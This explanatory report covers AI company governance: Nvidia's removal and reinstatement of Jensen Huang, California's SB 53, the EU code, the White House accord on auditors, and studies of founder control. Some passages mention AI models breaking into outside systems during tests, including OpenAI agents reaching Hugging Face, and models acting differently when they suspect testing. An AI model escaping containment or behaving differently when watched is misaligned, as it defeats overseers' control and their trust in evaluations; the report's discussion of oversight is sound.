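Huang had led Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, for 33 years. *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was its largest individual shareholder but had no extra votes and could not choose the board by himself. *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts his stake in March 2026 at 3.58%. At a company value of $4 trillion, that stake was worth about $143 billion.

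| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Huang tells staff that he was unfaithful to his wife. The board opens an investigation into reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and says it has confidence in him. |
| 10 | The independent directors hire Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to investigate. |
| 11 | The board accepts Huang's resignation. |
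| 12 | Nvidia announces it. Finance chief Colette Kress becomes interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones becomes the board's first chair. |
| 17 | Huang offers to return. Hours later Jones says the board does not intend to reinstate him. |
| 22 | President Trump publicly calls for his return. |
| 23 | The directors vote unanimously to reinstate him. |

Nvidia did not explain Huang's departure on November 12, when it thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". Five days later, Jones told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026) also reports that the board had hired a search firm, Heidrick & Struggles, to find a permanent successor.

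Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, suggested that the board's intervention might close a period in corporate governance, especially for companies at the frontier of AI. This was a reasonable view on November 16, because the board had parted with one of the world's most successful founders over his conduct, and he had no special shares that would have let him stop it. However, Huang returned a week later.

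### Established facts and allegations

Huang has admitted the infidelity, and in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* he wrote that there was "no excuse" for it. He has also acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia.

According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency and are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. These remain allegations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told senators he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. Axios has relayed reports of an affair with someone who reported directly to him.

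The public evidence does not establish that Huang gave anyone secrets or that the relationship affected a sale. Nvidia said on November 8 that its board had no reason to believe secrets had been compromised, but the directors had only just begun looking into the matter. Trump later said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

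### Why the directors changed their minds

When it reinstated Huang, Nvidia said that its directors had met with him several times and were satisfied with his candor and his ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Their own investigation would continue, and Huang promised to cooperate with it.

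Trump claimed much of the credit. He told CNBC that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*). Huang later testified that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The administration had not been unanimous. Fortune reported on November 15 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said many of Nvidia's executives would be removed if the company were a bank.

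Investors wanted Huang back too. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value in the weeks before his return, Bomey writes, and its shares rose more than 30% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Both pressures favored his return, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

The timing suggests that the government's role was important. When the board turned Huang down on November 17, he already had the support of Trump, Musk and a growing petition, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The directors also knew what his exit had done to the share price. Of the reasons they gave six days later, only the government's assurance could not have come from an investor.

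The board had a reasonable case for relying on the government's assurance, since its ten directors could not find out for themselves whether a foreign spy agency had compromised their chief executive, and the government employs people to investigate exactly that. But the assurance came from an administration whose president had publicly asked for Huang's return. The board acted before its own investigator had finished, and it has not said who gave the assurance or what it contained.

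Nvidia also has unusual reasons to keep the government happy, since federal export rules determine which chips it may sell to China. A director could sincerely think that refusing the President would hurt shareholders. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, told the Associated Press that the affair was a sign of "crony capitalism". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is investigating whether Nvidia misled investors and the public, worried that the President's intervention would affect how the federal government enforces the law.

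### Objections to the board

The governance scholars reporters consulted were mostly scathing. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, told Bomey that the reversal showed "a total lack of backbone" and asked how the directors could rely on Huang's statements after he had hidden the affair from them. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said the whole board should resign. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown, asked what constraints the board could still put on Huang if he could get away with this.

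Jaworski's question is the hardest for the directors to answer. A board restrains chief executives mainly by being able to dismiss them, and Huang and Nvidia's other managers now know that this board could not keep him out for two weeks. Bloomberg reported that the directors did not consult Nvidia's senior leadership and told them only at the last minute, so an executive who had helped Kress run the company without Huang might now hesitate to report a problem.

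In *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, Huamani and Chan (2026) point to the directors' long service. Jones, Mark Stevens and Tench Coxe joined when Nvidia began in 1993, and Brooke Seawell followed four years later. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told them that directors stop being independent after about eight years. By that test, half of the ten-member board is no longer independent. But long friendship can't fully explain Huang's reinstatement, because the same people had earlier accepted his resignation and the newer directors also voted for his return.

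The directors' best reply is that their duty is to shareholders, who plainly wanted him. Jones said the decision was in the interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The decision also came with some new checks. A standing committee of independent directors will oversee national security and export controls, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. That reporting line gives the directors information that has not passed through Huang, though it will not help much if they are unwilling to act on it.

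Nvidia's board voted unanimously to remove Huang and later voted unanimously to reinstate him. All of its directors kept their seats, whereas most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost theirs when the company's staff forced his return.

### The Senate hearing of December 3

The inquiries continued after Huang's return. House members questioned him privately for more than 11 hours on December 1, and two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he had fallen short of Nvidia's standards and was "deeply sorry", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

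Huang's most important admission was that he now believed Nvidia's best chips were being smuggled into China, which he and the company had long denied. He testified that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control what happened to its chips further along the supply chain.

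Senators of both parties doubted Huang. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, said she could not tell whether she was seeing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Katie Britt, a Republican, put his mistakes down to arrogance. Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. He has not accepted that accusation, and no court has tested it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces her opening statement, in which she said the main questions were about chip sales and national security, not his private life.

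Several senators wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. This would let them question the directors under oath about what the government had told the board before it changed its mind. Neither shareholders nor journalists have been able to find this out. During the hearing, Trump posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to do his work if it found nothing important.

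Huang's protection is therefore less secure than Musk's. Trump could change his mind, and Warren is due to chair the committee after the Democrats' midterm victory. Investors could also lose enthusiasm if the inquiries find something worse or Nvidia's sales fall. Musk would keep his majority at SpaceX through all of those events.

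## Governments begin to prescribe how AI companies are organized

The US government had no vote at Nvidia, but its assurances helped bring Jensen Huang back as chief executive. Governments have also begun to specify in writing which safety procedures, teams and committees an AI company should have. California and the European Union have done so through laws that carry fines, and the White House through a voluntary accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026. All three cover companies that were never charities, unlike the conditions that two attorneys general placed on OpenAI in 2025.

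### California's SB 53

Governments began by seeking voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to promise to test their models before release and share information about risks. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called these commitments "an important bridge to government action". The companies remained largely free to decide who did this work and who checked it.

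California turned some of this into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, and ensure staff follow the procedure. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

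California requires each company to write its own rules and follow them, but the state does not decide how much risk is acceptable. If a company promised in its framework that a safety panel would review every new model, and managers released one without the review, the state's attorney general could seek a fine. The company could remove the promise before the release, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

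SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter. The law would not clearly protect someone in Tomek Korbak's position, because METR, the evaluator he dealt with at OpenAI, is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

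SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a model that deceives its developer counts only in certain circumstances. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the law may not have required a report.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives them a standard way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the same duties in some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it.

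The safety chapter prescribes more of a company's management than SB 53 does. Signatories must make a board committee or similar body responsible for overseeing systemic risk. They must also have an executive who does not run research or product development monitor how the company handles that risk. Greg Brockman, for instance, could not hold this job at OpenAI because he is in charge of its products. Someone else must check that the whole arrangement works.

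| | California's SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sees the safety documents | The public | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | The company must explain how it uses them | Mandatory, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can find no suitable evaluator |
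| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so California's fine is unlikely to deter it from a profitable violation. It might, however, lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules. The same company could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026, for breaches of the AI Act itself, not of the code.

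### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a summer in which several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives who signed the accord alongside the President. Five had founded or co-founded the company they signed for: Amodei (Anthropic), Brockman (OpenAI), Huang (Nvidia), Musk (xAI) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

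Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which calls for four layers of oversight in each company:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, and stops them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
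3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Bank regulators expect a similar arrangement, so the accord also fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how state pressure leads organizations to copy each other's structures.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment on board oversight is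 less firm, as each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

This timetable lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will use. The company writes those standards itself, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

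The accord calls for independent directors at every company but does not change founders' control, so the board committee will also be more independent at some companies than at others. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta control enough votes to replace a director who insists on an expensive delay. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, so a committee member who displeased the founders could keep the seat.

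### What an auditor can check

A company's rules might forbid a model under test from reaching the internet and require that an alarm reach an engineer within ten minutes if it does. An auditor can try to get a test model past the barrier, compare the alarms with records of what earlier models did, and measure how quickly engineers responded. At OpenAI, an auditor with the right records could have found the early warnings that staff set aside in the Hugging Face case.

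It is much harder to show that a model will behave well in future. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI systems deceive people, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models can act differently when they suspect they are being tested. The accord also has auditors assess whether controls operate "as intended", so a company that intends to accept a large risk could pass if it follows its own procedure for accepting it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a favorable report may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

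Auditors can also examine only what the company shows them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. In November METR reported that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how this finding worried people who fear that AI will soon build its successors without human help.

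OpenAI has been more restrictive. Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, but the program OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives four organizations narrower assignments. Apollo Research will have a team of six spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two organizations are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

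Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly, especially so soon after OpenAI had fired three safety researchers.

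OpenAI answered that this kind of assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to tell what it did not see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's pledge. If he is right, the accord committed OpenAI to less than its chief executive had already promised.

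### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and would normally pay for the audit. An auditor who expects to lose the contract after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could even audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.

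Financial auditing has the same basic conflict, and US law tries to limit it. A listed company's audit committee, not its managers, must hire the auditor, and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. Congress added these rules in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for Enron than from checking its accounts. The accord could easily have included the first rule, since it already requires a board committee.

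Some AI evaluators have tried to protect their independence themselves. METR has historically declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and Anthropic maintains that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written an independence standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

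His example is an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation. A cooling-off period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would address that case, and OpenAI's program includes some rules on this. He also points out that an evaluator needs the company's permission to come back the next year, which creates pressure even on evaluators who refuse the company's money. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that pressure.

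### Breaking a voluntary promise

The accord itself would impose no penalty if Meta had no auditor on January 1. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that safety advocates replied that this is different from being enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

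IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. This defense has some merit, because a law would have taken longer and the signatories accepted that governments might later turn the four layers into regulations. A promise that specifies an auditor and a date is also easier to check than a general promise to be careful.

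Other laws could indirectly give the accord some force. All six companies except OpenAI have publicly traded shares, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. If a company wrote the outside audit into its published framework, California could fine it under SB 53 for skipping the audit. Neither route would help much against a company that hired a weak auditor and described the arrangement accurately.

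In October the task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies had good reason to take the warning seriously, because the government had already forced one of them to withdraw its best models.

### The June order and Anthropic's withdrawn models

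On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to advanced models before releasing them. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its release, and the threshold for which models qualify is classified.

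Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what US companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

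A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request, so the accord may be more effective than its text suggests. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time, and they could use it just as easily against a company that kept every promise in the accord. It also bypasses companies' own governance structures. Anthropic's directors and trustees could not have kept the models on sale, however safe they judged them to be.

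### A lawsuit on the public's behalf

People who neither own shares in an AI company nor work for it have few ways to influence it. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits went to court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

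The nonprofits are asking for far more than the accord or SB 53 requires, and no court has yet accepted their claims. They must first show that they have lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice it is challenging. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to halt an industry, and that a court should make this decision instead of a legislature.

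The companies would struggle to dismiss a danger as fanciful in court after their own leaders had warned the public about it. But if such warnings can help shut down a company, its lawyers may advise executives to stop giving them, and the public would then learn less about the risks from the people best placed to see them. The nonprofits could fairly reply that a warning does the public little good if the person giving it carries on with the work anyway.

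### Secrecy, cost and political pressure

Much of the new oversight takes place out of public view. Companies send their EU safety reports mainly to regulators. Under the accord, auditors' findings go to a board committee, and nobody is required to publish them. The Information reported in early November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

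Some secrecy is necessary because a full report on how a model got past its safeguards could help someone attack it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for using evaluators, who can examine sensitive material and publish their conclusions without revealing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice in computer security. These reasons justify delays and omissions, but not withholding an auditor's overall verdict.

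A second complaint is that rules of this kind favor large companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. Desai warns that smaller developers could be unable to afford the process. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, but a well-funded startup with few customers could then train a dangerous model under lighter rules. The accord binds only its six signatories for now, but they have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If Congress later turned those standards into law, smaller competitors would have to follow rules that the largest companies had written.

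Officials could also use oversight to reward friends and punish critics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have already been attacked for their ties to the effective altruism movement. It is fair to ask whether those ties affect the evaluators' independence, but an administration could also cite them to push out evaluators whose findings it disliked. Toner and McCauley called for regulation in 2024 because they thought companies could not govern themselves, and their argument works best for rules that apply to everyone and that courts can enforce. A company accused of violating SB 53 can read the provision and contest the fine in court. But when the threshold for government testing is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating companies alike.

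## What studies of other founder-led companies found

Researchers have studied founders, investors and unequal voting rights at thousands of companies outside AI, and their results bear on both criticisms. If hired managers and outside directors mainly serve investors, investors should do better when a founder gives up power, and several studies support this for young companies. If founders' votes make the other structures pointless, founders with extra votes should be harder to remove, but the newest studies give little support to this. Almost all of the studies measure gains and losses to shareholders, and none measures harm to the public.

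### Venture capital and outside chief executives

Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture capital and the professionalization of start-up firms*, studied 170 Silicon Valley startups using hand-collected data. Those with venture capital were more likely to have formal personnel policies and stock option plans and to hire a head of marketing. They also replaced the founder with an outside chief executive more often and sooner, whether or not the founder agreed. *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup* explains that an "outsider" here is anyone who was not a founder, including someone promoted from within. About 40% of the replaced founders stayed at the company in another job.

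The main weakness of Hellmann and Puri's study is that venture capitalists choose which companies to fund. They may prefer startups that were about to hire experienced managers anyway, in which case the investors did not cause all of the change. The sample is also small and comes from one region. Still, the findings fit the critics' claim that professionalization tends to follow investors' money. Hellmann and Puri did not measure whether the founders' purpose suffered.

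### Founder control and the value of a startup

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, asked whether startups are worth less when founders keep control. He surveyed 6,130 American technology and life sciences startups between 2005 and 2012 and scored each from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. About half of the startups answered in more than one year, so he could track how each one's value changed when its score did. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as one having a better original idea.

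Wasserman reports that each additional point of founder control lowers a startup's valuation by 17.1% to 22.0%. His coefficients imply a fall of 14.6% to 18.0%, because the published percentages describe the rise in value when a founder gives up a point. At 14.6% per point, a startup worth $100 million with a score of 0 would be worth about $73 million with a score of 2. He found no significant effect in startups up to two years old, but a clear one from the third year onward.

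He thinks founders often have the right skills for building a product but not for selling it or running a larger organization. His example is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology and gave investors three of its five board seats. The board replaced him with Richard Williams, who led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne said he could never have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next startup, New Relic, he made sure to keep control of the board.

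The weakness is that a high valuation may also lead to a loss of control, because a startup that is doing well attracts venture capitalists, who then ask for board seats. Comparing a company with itself does not solve this problem, and Wasserman does not assume that the effect runs in only one direction.

### How Ewens and Marx separated cause from correlation

Investors often replace a founder because the company is in trouble, so startups with replaced founders may do worse than others even if the new managers helped. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, dealt with this problem in four steps.

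1. **The simple comparison.** They collected data on 11,929 venture-backed startups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder. These startups were less likely to go public or find a buyer at an attractive price.
2. **An outside cause.** They looked for something that affected whether investors could replace a founder but had nothing to do with how well the startup was doing. They chose non-compete agreements, contracts that forbid employees to leave for a competitor. Fourteen states changed how strictly they enforced these agreements between 1995 and 2016.
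3. **A check on that cause.** Strict enforcement makes it harder to hire an experienced executive away from another company. As expected, investors replaced fewer founders where enforcement became stricter and more where it became looser.
4. **The adjusted comparison.** They then estimated the effect of replacement using only the differences in replacement that the law changes predicted.

In a hypothetical example of the last step, looser enforcement raises the number of startups that replace a founder from 15 in 100 to 20 in 100, and the number that succeed from 20 to 22. If the law affects success only through replacement, the five extra replacements produce the two extra successes, so replacing a founder raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points.

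The adjusted comparison reversed the result. In one version, from Ewens and Marx's *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*, startups that replaced a founder were 6 percentage points less likely to succeed in the simple comparison, but 42 points more likely to after the adjustment. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 73 points. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether.

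This method fails if the law changes affected startups in other ways. For instance, looser enforcement also makes it easier for startups to hire engineers and for competitors to hire them away. The estimate covers only founders whose replacement depended on how easily investors could find an outsider, so it is of little use for judging founders whom investors would have kept regardless.

Results in Denmark were more mixed. Chen and Thompson (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 startups and found that those that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. They suggest that startups replace founders whose ability does not match the quality of the business, so a less able founder gives way to a better manager and a very able founder to a weaker one. They expected this to make replacement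 most common among the worst and the best startups, which would explain both results, but they had no law change to help them separate cause from correlation.

### Founders who stay in charge

In *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?*, Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun (2017) compared companies by who owned them and who ran them. They used the World Management Survey, in which interviewers score companies on everyday practices such as setting targets, tracking results and dealing with poor performance. They found that companies run by their founders had the lowest scores of any group, and that this gap was associated with worse business performance.

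The researchers considered three explanations and found support for two. Some founders do not realize how weak their company's practices are. Others may keep inefficient practices because these preserve their power. A founder who personally approves every promotion, for example, may resist written criteria that would let other managers decide. They found no evidence for the third, that the surrounding institutions give founders too little reason to improve.

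The comparison is a correlation, and it may not apply well to technology companies. Sadun cautioned in Business Insider's *Here's Proof That Most Founders Make Bad CEOs* that the survey results are only averages, mostly for manufacturers, and that her team had studied startups less.

The stock market evidence is more favorable to founders. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied large listed US companies from 1993 to 2002, 11% of which still had their founder as chief executive. Amble (2006), in *Founder-led firms do better on the stock market*, puts the sample at 2,327 companies. An investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% a year after allowing for industry and other differences.

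Fahlenbrach also found that founders spent more on research and equipment and made more focused acquisitions. This is some of the best evidence for Paul Graham's view in "Founder Mode" that founders can run large companies well. But these founders had kept their jobs until their companies were large and listed, so the sample leaves out most of those who failed or whom investors replaced.

A different bias makes founders look worse than they are in these comparisons. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2009), found that founders tend to step down as chief executive after a period of good results. Some of the most successful companies are therefore counted as having a hired chief executive. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that companies run by their founders still performed better.

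### Returns after a dual-class listing

Dual-class companies, whose shares carry unequal votes, used to be rare on the US stock market. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 25 among the 380 companies that went public in 2000, or about 7%, and 37 among the 90 in 2025, or 41%. He also calculated how the shares performed over the three years after listing, starting from the first day's closing price.

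| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

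Unequal votes did not ruin these investors, but the figures do not show that this arrangement helped them. Founders can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies may have both unequal votes and high returns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) summarizes research that supports this explanation. In that research, founders were more likely to have control when they had more bargaining power, and when their companies were young and held valuable patents.

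Dual-class companies also differ in who runs or controls them. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews a study by Laura Field and Michelle Lowry of listings from 1988 to 2017. Only about a third of the dual-class companies had a founder as chief executive or chair. In 22%, a parent company held the extra votes.

### How the value of extra votes changes with age

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed dual-class companies for longer. According to Adams and Ferreira, the three researchers matched 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size, industry and profitability. They measured value with Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium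 of about 14%.

The premium disappeared as companies aged, and from the seventh year dual-class companies were worth less than comparable ones, by about 0.2 on the same scale. Only companies with relatively young founders in management, under 49, had a premium at listing. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake had grown. The weakness is again that companies in high demand may get both a high price and unequal votes, and matching companies on size and profit cannot remove that effect.

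Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones traded about 9% above comparable companies but lost that premium as they aged, and their profit margins, productivity and innovation also declined relative to others. Yet only 15% of the dual-class companies that had listed since 1994 gave up their unequal voting rights by the end of the study period.

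A 2025 study of Belgium before the Second World War comes closer to an experiment. In the 1930s the stock exchange printed one asterisk beside companies that had been founded with unequal votes and two beside those that had added them later. Parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934. Shareholders of the companies with one asterisk barely reacted to the marks and reacted slightly negatively to the abolition. At companies with two asterisks, share prices fell when the marks appeared and rose when Parliament abolished unequal votes. This suggests that investors thought unequal votes more harmful when a company adopted them later. But Adams and Ferreira point out that a new law moves many share prices at once, which can make such results look more certain than they are.

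### Whether founder control should expire

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel oppose permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best leader when a company goes public, but argue that markets change and people age, so the founder may no longer be the best choice 20 years later. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while people went to court over his mental capacity.

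They also worry about founders who sell shares but keep their votes. Suppose a founder controls a company with 10% of its shares. The founder can choose a plan that costs the company $5 billion but brings the founder $600 million in private benefits, such as business for another company the founder owns. The founder's share of the loss is $500 million, so the founder gains $100 million while the other shareholders lose $4.5 billion. For the same reason, a founder may keep the extra votes even when giving them up would make the company more valuable.

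Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want extra votes to expire after a set period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Such a rule is called a sunset provision.

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend lasting control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that founders want control so they can carry out a plan whose value they cannot prove to outsiders. For example, a founder may expect a product to take eight years. After three years of losses, shareholders cannot tell whether the founder is right, and if they have the votes they may stop the project too early. A founder who expects this might choose a quicker, less valuable project from the start. If the plan works, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani still want courts to stop controllers from enriching themselves at other shareholders'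 expense.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether outside shareholders can judge a founder's plan well enough to be trusted with the decision. A renewable time limit partly addresses Goshen and Hamdani's concern, because a founder with a good record could ask for more time, but it does not help a founder whose project still looks like a failure when shareholders vote.

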